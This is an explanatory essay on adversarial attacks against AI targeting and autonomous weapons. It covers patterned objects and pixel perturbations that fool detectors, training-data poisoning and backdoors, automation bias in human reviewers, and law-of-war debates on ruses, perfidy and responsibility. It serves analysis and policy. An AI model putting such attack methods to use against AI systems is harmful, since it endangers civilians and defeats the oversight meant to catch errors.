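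The argument for human review is strong in cases like the turtle or a patterned sheet on a bus, where the reviewer's errors are largely independent of the model's, at least when the reviewer has a good picture. It does not apply to deceptions that also work on people, such as a civilian lorry painted army green. The reviewer is then more likely to make the same mistake as the model, so the second check adds much less.

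Poor images also weaken human review. If a lorry covers only 6 by 3 pixels, the reviewer has little evidence for overruling the software. A radar image shows bright points and shadows rather than a recognisable bus, and people need training to interpret it. In either case, the reviewer may have only the software's label to rely on.

Time also limits human review. When Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, changes designed to fool several computer models also influenced the people's answers. A reviewer normally has longer than that, but may have many alerts to check. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports on US Air Force trials of software for commanders, including one trial in which AI recommended targets. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the trials for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that personnel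 have to set priorities under "intense time pressure".

The software could explain its label, for example by marking the parts of the image that most affected it. But Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model still labelled a slightly altered picture of a truck "truck", while the explanation marked only the cloudy sky. An adversary might use the same method to make a false label look well founded. Danks adds that accepting only explainable models might limit performance.

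A reviewer also cannot correct what the system never displays. Danks notes that some sensors process images themselves and pass on only what seems unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to check it. If the software has dropped a bus from the list of objects near a real tank, the reviewer may approve the strike without knowing about the passengers. Checking every proposed target would not catch this error, because the tank is correctly identified.

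Attackers can alter images in ways that a human reviewer would not notice. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, designed such an attack in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, using the US Army's video of military and civilian vehicles. Their pattern covers the whole image and changes no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. They designed one version using video of vehicles 1,500 metres away, and at the other distances it lowered the detector's mean average precision by more than 95% in the median case. An operator watching the video could still see the vehicles, but the software would not mark them.

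This attack requires a full copy of the model and access to the camera or its data link. Encryption, access controls and checks on software updates are therefore useful against it, but they do not stop a pattern painted on a vehicle. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful attack of this kind unlikely but potentially severe. They tested only hiding objects from the model, but note that related methods can create false ones.

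### When people trust the machine

Even a reviewer who could spot the error may accept the machine's answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play a drone operator. Participants saw eight pictures, each for less than a second and marked as friend or enemy. One picture then returned without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed a friend or an enemy and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random.

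When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones, no better than chance. They had committed to an answer before hearing the advice, so requiring reviewers to record their own judgement first may not be enough. However, the participants were not trained operators and had to rely on memory. A reviewer who can keep looking at a clear picture of a bus has a much better reason to disagree with the system.

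People's familiarity with AI also seems to affect how much they rely on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new targeting system could therefore leave operators in the group that relies on AI too much.

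The road example from earlier sections shows what such trust could cost. With a pattern on 50 civilian vehicles, the system produced 29.5 false alarms a day. Suppose a reviewer who looks carefully rejects 90% of them. About 3 would remain. If the same reviewer simply accepts the machine's label half the time, the number becomes

$$29.5 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1) \approx 16$$

The review would still prevent almost half of the errors, but more than five times as many would get through as with careful checking, because the reviewer would be using the same ability less often.

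### Attacks without a reviewer

Some weapons choose and strike a target after the operator has lost contact or has no time to intervene, so the remaining safeguards are limits set in advance. According to Amoroso and colleagues, the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

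Limiting the types of target a weapon may attack would remove some scenarios. If a weapon may attack only warships, misclassifying a villager's bag as a rifle has no effect. The limit helps much less if an adversary can imitate the permitted targets, such as armoured vehicles on land. A ban on targeting people would not protect the passengers of a bus misclassified as an armoured vehicle.

Restricting where a system can operate works best where there are no civilians to mislabel, such as at sea or in an evacuated area. This depends on the deployer having correct information about the area, and civilians may return after an evacuation. The approach is harder to use on supply roads in Ukraine, which military and civilian traffic share.

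Limiting how long the weapon is active reduces the number of civilian vehicles it encounters. If traffic on the example road is even throughout the day, the 29.5 false alarms fall to about 1.2 when the weapon is active for one hour. But if the adversary knows the hour and sends all 50 patterned vehicles then, the expected number rises to about 20. A limit on the number of attacks is harder to defeat. A drone with one warhead can strike only once, however many false targets it encounters, although a large swarm would weaken that protection.

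Amoroso and colleagues warn that a system that seemed understandable and predictable may suddenly stop being so under attack. Limits based on its behaviour in ordinary trials may therefore be too loose. They also support a proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on autonomous weapons, for weapons to automatically record how operators were involved in each strike. Such records could show whether a person had really checked the target, though they would not stop the strike.

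### What US policy requires

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them.

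The directive also requires realistic tests that show a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. An adversarial pattern would be such a countermeasure, but the directive sets no maximum rate at which a pattern may cause false targets. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the system must be tested again. This rule is sensible for protecting civilians, but retesting lengthens the time $T_d$ during which a known pattern still works.

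The Pentagon probably could not carry out such tests properly when it issued this version. In March 2025, more than two years later, Bastian said in DARPA's announcement of SABER that there was no well-developed way to assess the vulnerabilities of AI systems already in use on the battlefield. Better tests would also have to include civilian objects. If testers put adversarial patterns only on tanks and count how many the weapon misses, they will not find out whether it attacks a bus with a pattern on its roof.

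## Who is responsible under the law of war when a deceived system harms civilians?

When a deceived weapon kills civilians, the party that fired it is normally responsible. Lawyers disagree about when responsibility passes to the party that deceived the weapon. No treaty has a rule on adversarial examples, so lawyers apply older rules on deception and attack, most of which are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but many of its rules bind them as customary law, which applies whether or not a state has signed a treaty.

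### Deception as a lawful ruse

The Protocol allows ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule. Examples include smokescreens, camouflage and false radio messages. Kwik points to a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare that also lists false electronic, optical or acoustic signals, and he thinks this description fits adversarial patterns very well. On this view, if a deceived sentry gun fires at the wrong thing, its owner is still the attacker, just as the side that drops a bomb is still the attacker when enemy misdirection makes it miss.

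The deployer therefore has the duties of an attacker. Besides distinction, it must respect proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to check that the target is military and choosing weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. Its precautions must allow for enemy tricks it can foresee. In Kwik's view, a deployer that released badly poisoned systems could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. A court would also need proof of a commander's state of mind to convict him of a war crime.

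The deceiver has fewer duties, unless its deception counts as an attack. It must take constant care to spare civilians, direct its operations only at military objectives, and protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Kwik concludes that the deceiver must not use a pattern that would obviously make the weapon shoot into a crowded street. But it does not have to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain, as an attacker would, so neither side weighs them if the deployer cannot detect the deception.

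The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and handing out figurines is not itself violent. Cyber operations raise the same problem, because code is harmless until it makes something else fail, so lawyers now generally judge them by their effects. The Tallinn Manual, an influential expert study of the law on cyber operations, treats an operation as an attack if those who launch it could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or damage objects.

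### When responsibility passes to the deceiver

Under a rule in the Oslo Manual (2020), a group of experts' shared reading of the law, whoever takes control of an enemy's weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the degree and for as long as they control it. An adversarial pattern gives only partial control. In such cases, according to Kwik's summary of the experts' commentary, responsibility depends on what the hacker wanted and knew. Hackers are responsible for the result if they knowingly make the weapon fire at a target or type of target of their choice, or if they want it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. A hacker who only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate may breach the duty of constant care, but Kwik takes the commentary to mean that the attack still counts as the deployer's.

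The Manual is not binding, and its rule concerns "cyber hacking", a term the experts left undefined. Applying the rule to a printed figurine is therefore an argument by analogy.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, offers another view. According to Kwik, Boothby's *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies* (2018) uses the word "parry" for turning violence away from its intended object. Someone who parries does not become the attacker, because they do not take over the weapon to use it as their own. Boothby contrasts this with a defender who in effect chooses the target, or the kind of target, that the weapon will hit.

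Boothby was more tentative in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it against the enemy. He finds it difficult to describe merely deflecting the missile as an attack, and he expects the many cases in between to be hard. Most adversarial patterns are in-between cases, because they change what a weapon does without giving anyone control of it.

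Kwik asks whether the adversary could reasonably foresee the harm. In his view, a deception that deliberately turns a weapon on civilians or the deployer's own forces is always an attack. If the adversary does not care what the weapon hits, the deception is still an attack when harm to people or property is reasonably foreseeable. Kwik deliberately goes further than the Oslo Manual here. He would give an attacker's duties to the party that knows about the pattern, because even the most careful deployer often cannot detect it before it takes effect.

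### The sentry gun at the market

Suppose a sentry gun at the edge of an occupied town fires into the market because of an adversarial pattern and kills shoppers. The case has three versions. In the first, the adversary wanted to kill the shoppers and handed out figurines that the gun classifies as rifles. In the second, it wanted to get its soldiers past the gun, so it put up a large pattern that makes the gun detect rifles all over the scene, knowing that the market was within range. In the third, it tampered with the gun's training data months earlier to make the gun fire more readily, without knowing where the deployer would use it.

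| The adversary's aim | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have the shoppers shot | Adversary responsible | Adversary responsible | Adversary's attack |
| To distract the gun, foreseeing that it will hit shoppers | Deployer's attack, though the adversary may breach its duty of care | Probably a parry, so the deployer's attack | Adversary's attack |
| To make the gun less reliable at some later time and place | Deployer's attack | Deployer's attack | Deployer's attack, though the adversary may breach its duty of care |

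Under all three views, the adversary is responsible when it wants to kill the shoppers. Kwik adds that it would be violating the Protocol's ban on attacking civilians and might be guilty of a war crime. All three views also agree that the adversary is not responsible in the tampering case, because too much depends on what the deployer does later. Kwik would treat a backdoor differently, since the adversary decides when and where to show the trigger.

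The disagreement is about the distraction. Kwik's test, unlike the Oslo Manual and Boothby's approach, would require the adversary to weigh the shoppers' lives against the value of getting its soldiers past the gun. The adversary would have to consider whether it could put the pattern somewhere else or wait until the market had closed, and drop the plan if the expected deaths were excessive.

The answer can change if the adversary creates its distraction by putting the pattern on shoppers' handbags, because it has then chosen who will be shot. The Oslo Manual's wording seems to make the adversary responsible in that case, even though its aim was to protect its soldiers. The implication of Boothby's approach is less clear, because the adversary has picked the targets but is not trying to use the gun as its own weapon.

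Kwik's test protects the shoppers best, and some other legal analysis supports it. *Scenario 27*, part of an online legal toolkit from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, examines cases in which states redirect missiles. It argues that an act can be an attack without a motive to cause harm, partly because requiring one would give the parties an easy excuse. Under this analysis, it is enough that a party acts consciously, knowing the violent effects.

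But a test based on foreseeable harm can also make deceptions that spare lives unlawful. In one of the toolkit's incidents, a state learns that its missile is heading for a house with civilians inside and steers it into an empty car park. Under the toolkit's analysis, this is a new attack, and apparently an unlawful one because the car park is a civilian object, though the state then has conflicting duties. An adversary that tricked a sentry gun into firing on an empty barn could face the same problem.

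Britain's false reports in the Second World War, which drew German bombs onto residential areas, would be another difficult case for Kwik's test. The harm was foreseeable, yet he treats ordinary misinformation as a ruse. He could answer that a deployer can check a false report, whereas a pattern on a handbag looks harmless to anyone who inspects it. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how easily the deployer can discover the trick, and his test is based only on what the adversary could foresee.

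The British case also differs from most others because the bombs fell on Britain's own towns. The Protocol's definition of an attack covers only violence against the adversary. In another incident in *Scenario 27*, a state hacks an incoming missile and steers it towards a neighbourhood under its own control, and the commander points out that they will be able to accuse the enemy of a war crime. According to the analysis, redirecting the missile is not an attack because the state controls the neighbourhood. It must still take precautions to protect the civilians there, but the rules for attackers do not apply to it.

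In the market case, the occupier controls the town, so this exception would probably not help the adversary even if the shoppers were its own citizens. The exception would matter in a besieged town whose defenders used patterns to make enemy drones fire on the residents.

All three views depend on the adversary's state of mind, which is hard to prove. Kwik suggests inferring it from the design of the deception. A backdoor, for example, gives such precise control over the error that whoever triggered it almost certainly wanted the result. Usually only the deployer has the records needed to work out what went wrong, and the adversary can remove a pattern soon after it works. Kwik therefore expects his framework to be most useful to parties that want to obey the law and need to know their duties in advance.

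Sometimes nobody can foresee what a deceived system will do. In his earlier post for the Lieber Institute, Kwik describes an adversary that slips its own units into an enemy drone swarm to send false messages to the other drones. The swarm's behaviour emerges from many local interactions, so neither side may be able to predict it, and Kwik admits that his test gives no definite answer. Boothby raises a similar problem for criminal law. If one side's software chooses a target and the other side's defensive software interferes, causing an attack on civilians, it is unclear whom a court could convict.

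### What the deployer must still do

The deployer keeps its duties to civilians even when the deceiver counts as the attacker. Under the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations. Kwik compares this to the use of human shields, where an attacker may not carry out a disproportionate attack just because the enemy has illegally put civilians in the way.

Some of these duties apply before the weapon is used. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Kwik cites Boothby's view that a deployer must also do everything feasible to keep its systems robust against known kinds of interference that would make their use indiscriminate. A careful review can still miss a backdoor. Kwik would judge a deployer that took all reasonable steps to secure its data more leniently than one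 that recklessly approved a model trained on unsafe data.

Once the weapon is in use, commanders may rely on the review, but they must watch for signs that an enemy has compromised the system. The deployer must monitor it and step in if it becomes an unexpected danger to civilians. In the market case, the deployer may have had no way to foresee the first death. But if the deployer leaves the gun on after it has shot several unarmed people, the deployer is at fault for the later deaths, no matter who made the figurines. A deployer that relies on a person to stop such errors must also give that person the time and information to do so.

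Kwik limits these duties to deceptions that the deployer can foresee and identify. This limit excuses more when the deception is described more specifically. No deployer could have predicted that a vendor would hand out turtles at that market. But the turtle experiment was published in 2017, so a deployer can hardly claim that deception by patterned objects in general was unforeseeable.

### Soldiers who look protected

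An adversary can also deceive a system into sparing soldiers whom the deployer may lawfully attack. If the system simply fails to detect them, the deception resembles camouflage, which is a lawful ruse. But the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. Pretending to surrender and misusing the Red Cross emblem are standard examples. If soldiers learn that a white flag is often a trap, they will shoot at people who really are surrendering.

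Suppose soldiers wear the sunglasses from Kwik's example, and the system labels them "civilian" or "Red Cross staff". If they use the opportunity to kill the deployer's troops, this looks like perfidy. If they only slip past, their act doesn't meet the Protocol's definition, because they have not killed, injured or captured anyone. Lawyers sometimes call this "simple perfidy", and Kwik still considers it undesirable.

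Intent is also hard to prove, because an adversary trying to avoid detection may cause the system to output the label "civilian" by accident. Kwik thinks intent to abuse the law is easier to establish if the adversary set out to produce a protected label. The design of a targeted attack could be evidence of this, since a captured program written to produce the label "medical vehicle" would be hard to explain as an accident.

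Kwik also discusses tricking a system into reporting civilians who are not there on the roof of a military compound. The Protocol forbids using civilians as shields, but his first instinct is that the ban does not cover faking their presence, because this puts no actual civilian in danger. He compares it to spreading a false rumour that civilians live next to an arms depot.

### Whether anyone can betray a machine's confidence

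The ban on perfidy refers to an enemy's "confidence" and beliefs. In 2024, Kwik preferred to read these terms as applying to humans. On this reading, nobody can deceive a machine in the legal sense, because it only executes its programming. Kwik accepted that the case for perfidy is stronger if an operator cancels a strike after believing, from the software's output, that the target is protected.

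In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (June 2026), Kwik defends a different reading with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei. They describe a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits the codes of a humanitarian mission and moves like a medical evacuation. An enemy surveillance system classifies it as medical and a second system holds its fire, without any person misreading a signal. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill some of the defenders.

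White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that imitating protected status to deceive an enemy's system and harm people is perfidy under existing law. They propose to judge confidence by whether the signal caused the enemy's system to act as the law requires towards a protected person or object. The deceiver must have imitated protected status in a way designed to work on the system, obtained restraint as a result, and exploited that restraint to harm people. The intent must come from the people who designed or directed the deceiving system. The proposal does not cover a tactic that the deceiving system discovered by itself and no one foresaw.

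They warn of a "compliance paradox", in which the more reliably a system recognises and respects protected status, the more easily an enemy can exploit it by faking that status. If the law allowed such faking, armed forces would have a reason to make their systems ignore protective signs, which would put real ambulances at risk of attack. A similar danger arises when a deployer lowers its threshold for identifying targets because enemy trucks keep passing as civilian.

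White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that a system's consistency makes it vulnerable to this kind of deception. They are answering the objection that machines may be harder to deceive because they feel no pity for a wounded enemy. An enemy can test how a system applies a rule and then give it the exact input that will make it hold its fire. The signal need not mean anything to a person. In one of their examples, a convoy transmits what sounds like random noise, which the opposing side's model has learned to associate with medical vehicles. They would treat this as perfidy if the convoy's side designed the noise for that purpose and then exploited the result.

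The 2024 reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "believe", but the 2026 reading better fits the purpose of the rule. The 2026 reading also avoids an odd result in which a convoy's false label is perfidy if a human operator reads it but not if a second computer does. States have not settled which reading is correct. White, Kwik and Velenczei acknowledge that intent may be hard to prove and that the line between perfidy and ordinary electronic warfare is still unclear.

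### Does distinction rule out the weapon itself?

Some critics argue that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law because machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. If they are right, the deployer should never have switched on the sentry gun, even if no adversary was trying to deceive it. Nathan Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that these critics demand more than the law does. In his view, the principle of distinction mainly governs attacks, not weapons. A weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks may be lawful in a desert and unlawful in a city.

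Wood illustrates this with an enemy headquarters so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill all the civilians inside, usually 5 to 10. The commander could instead send an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. It would probably kill 3 to 5 civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that using the drone does not violate distinction, even if the commander knows about these mistakes. The commander would be directing either weapon at a military headquarters, and the bomb cannot distinguish between people at all. Since the drone would kill fewer civilians, the duty to take precautions would require him to choose it.

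Critics can reply that the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near the target, whereas the drone aims at her. Wood answers that a machine is not an agent and only carries out a process, so the relevant act is the commander's decision to send it against the headquarters. This answer depends on treating the whole operation as a single attack. If each shot counted as a separate attack, the commander would be sending a weapon that he expects to attack civilians several times.

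Deception creates another problem for Wood's example. He requires the weapon to be reliable enough for the commander to predict its mistakes, but an adversary can change how many it makes. If the adversary got the few dozen people who work in the office building next door to carry bags that the drone labels as rifles, and the commander had not confined the drone to the headquarters, it could kill far more than 20 civilians. By contrast, an adversarial pattern cannot make a bomb's blast larger. Wood could accept this and say that the commander must account for the risk, but that risk is much harder to estimate than the drone's ordinary mistakes with mops.

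The ICRC (2026) would rely less on the commander's estimate. In its August working paper, it recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Those weapons could not target a pickup that becomes a military objective only through its use. These rules would prohibit both Wood's drone and the sentry gun at the market, however well they performed in tests.

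### The UN negotiations

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A sentry gun that fires by itself fits this description. Software that only recommends targets to a person seems to fall outside it, although a pattern can deceive that software just as well.

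Kwik cites the group's 2019 report among the documents that have already raised hacking and similar enemy interference. He observes that these discussions usually treat interference as a problem for the weapon's owner and pay little attention to the duties of the party that interferes.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a UN preparatory committee. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on the text, which was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the deal. Outsiders therefore could not yet check what it required on reliability or resistance to interference. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the group did not decide the legal nature of the future agreement, so even a strict requirement would not yet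 bind anyone.

Governments may also read the text differently. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no standards beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

A review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". The ICRC regretted the outcome, noting that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations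 in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. For now, a deployer's duty to keep its weapons reliable under enemy interference comes from the existing rules on precautions and weapons review.
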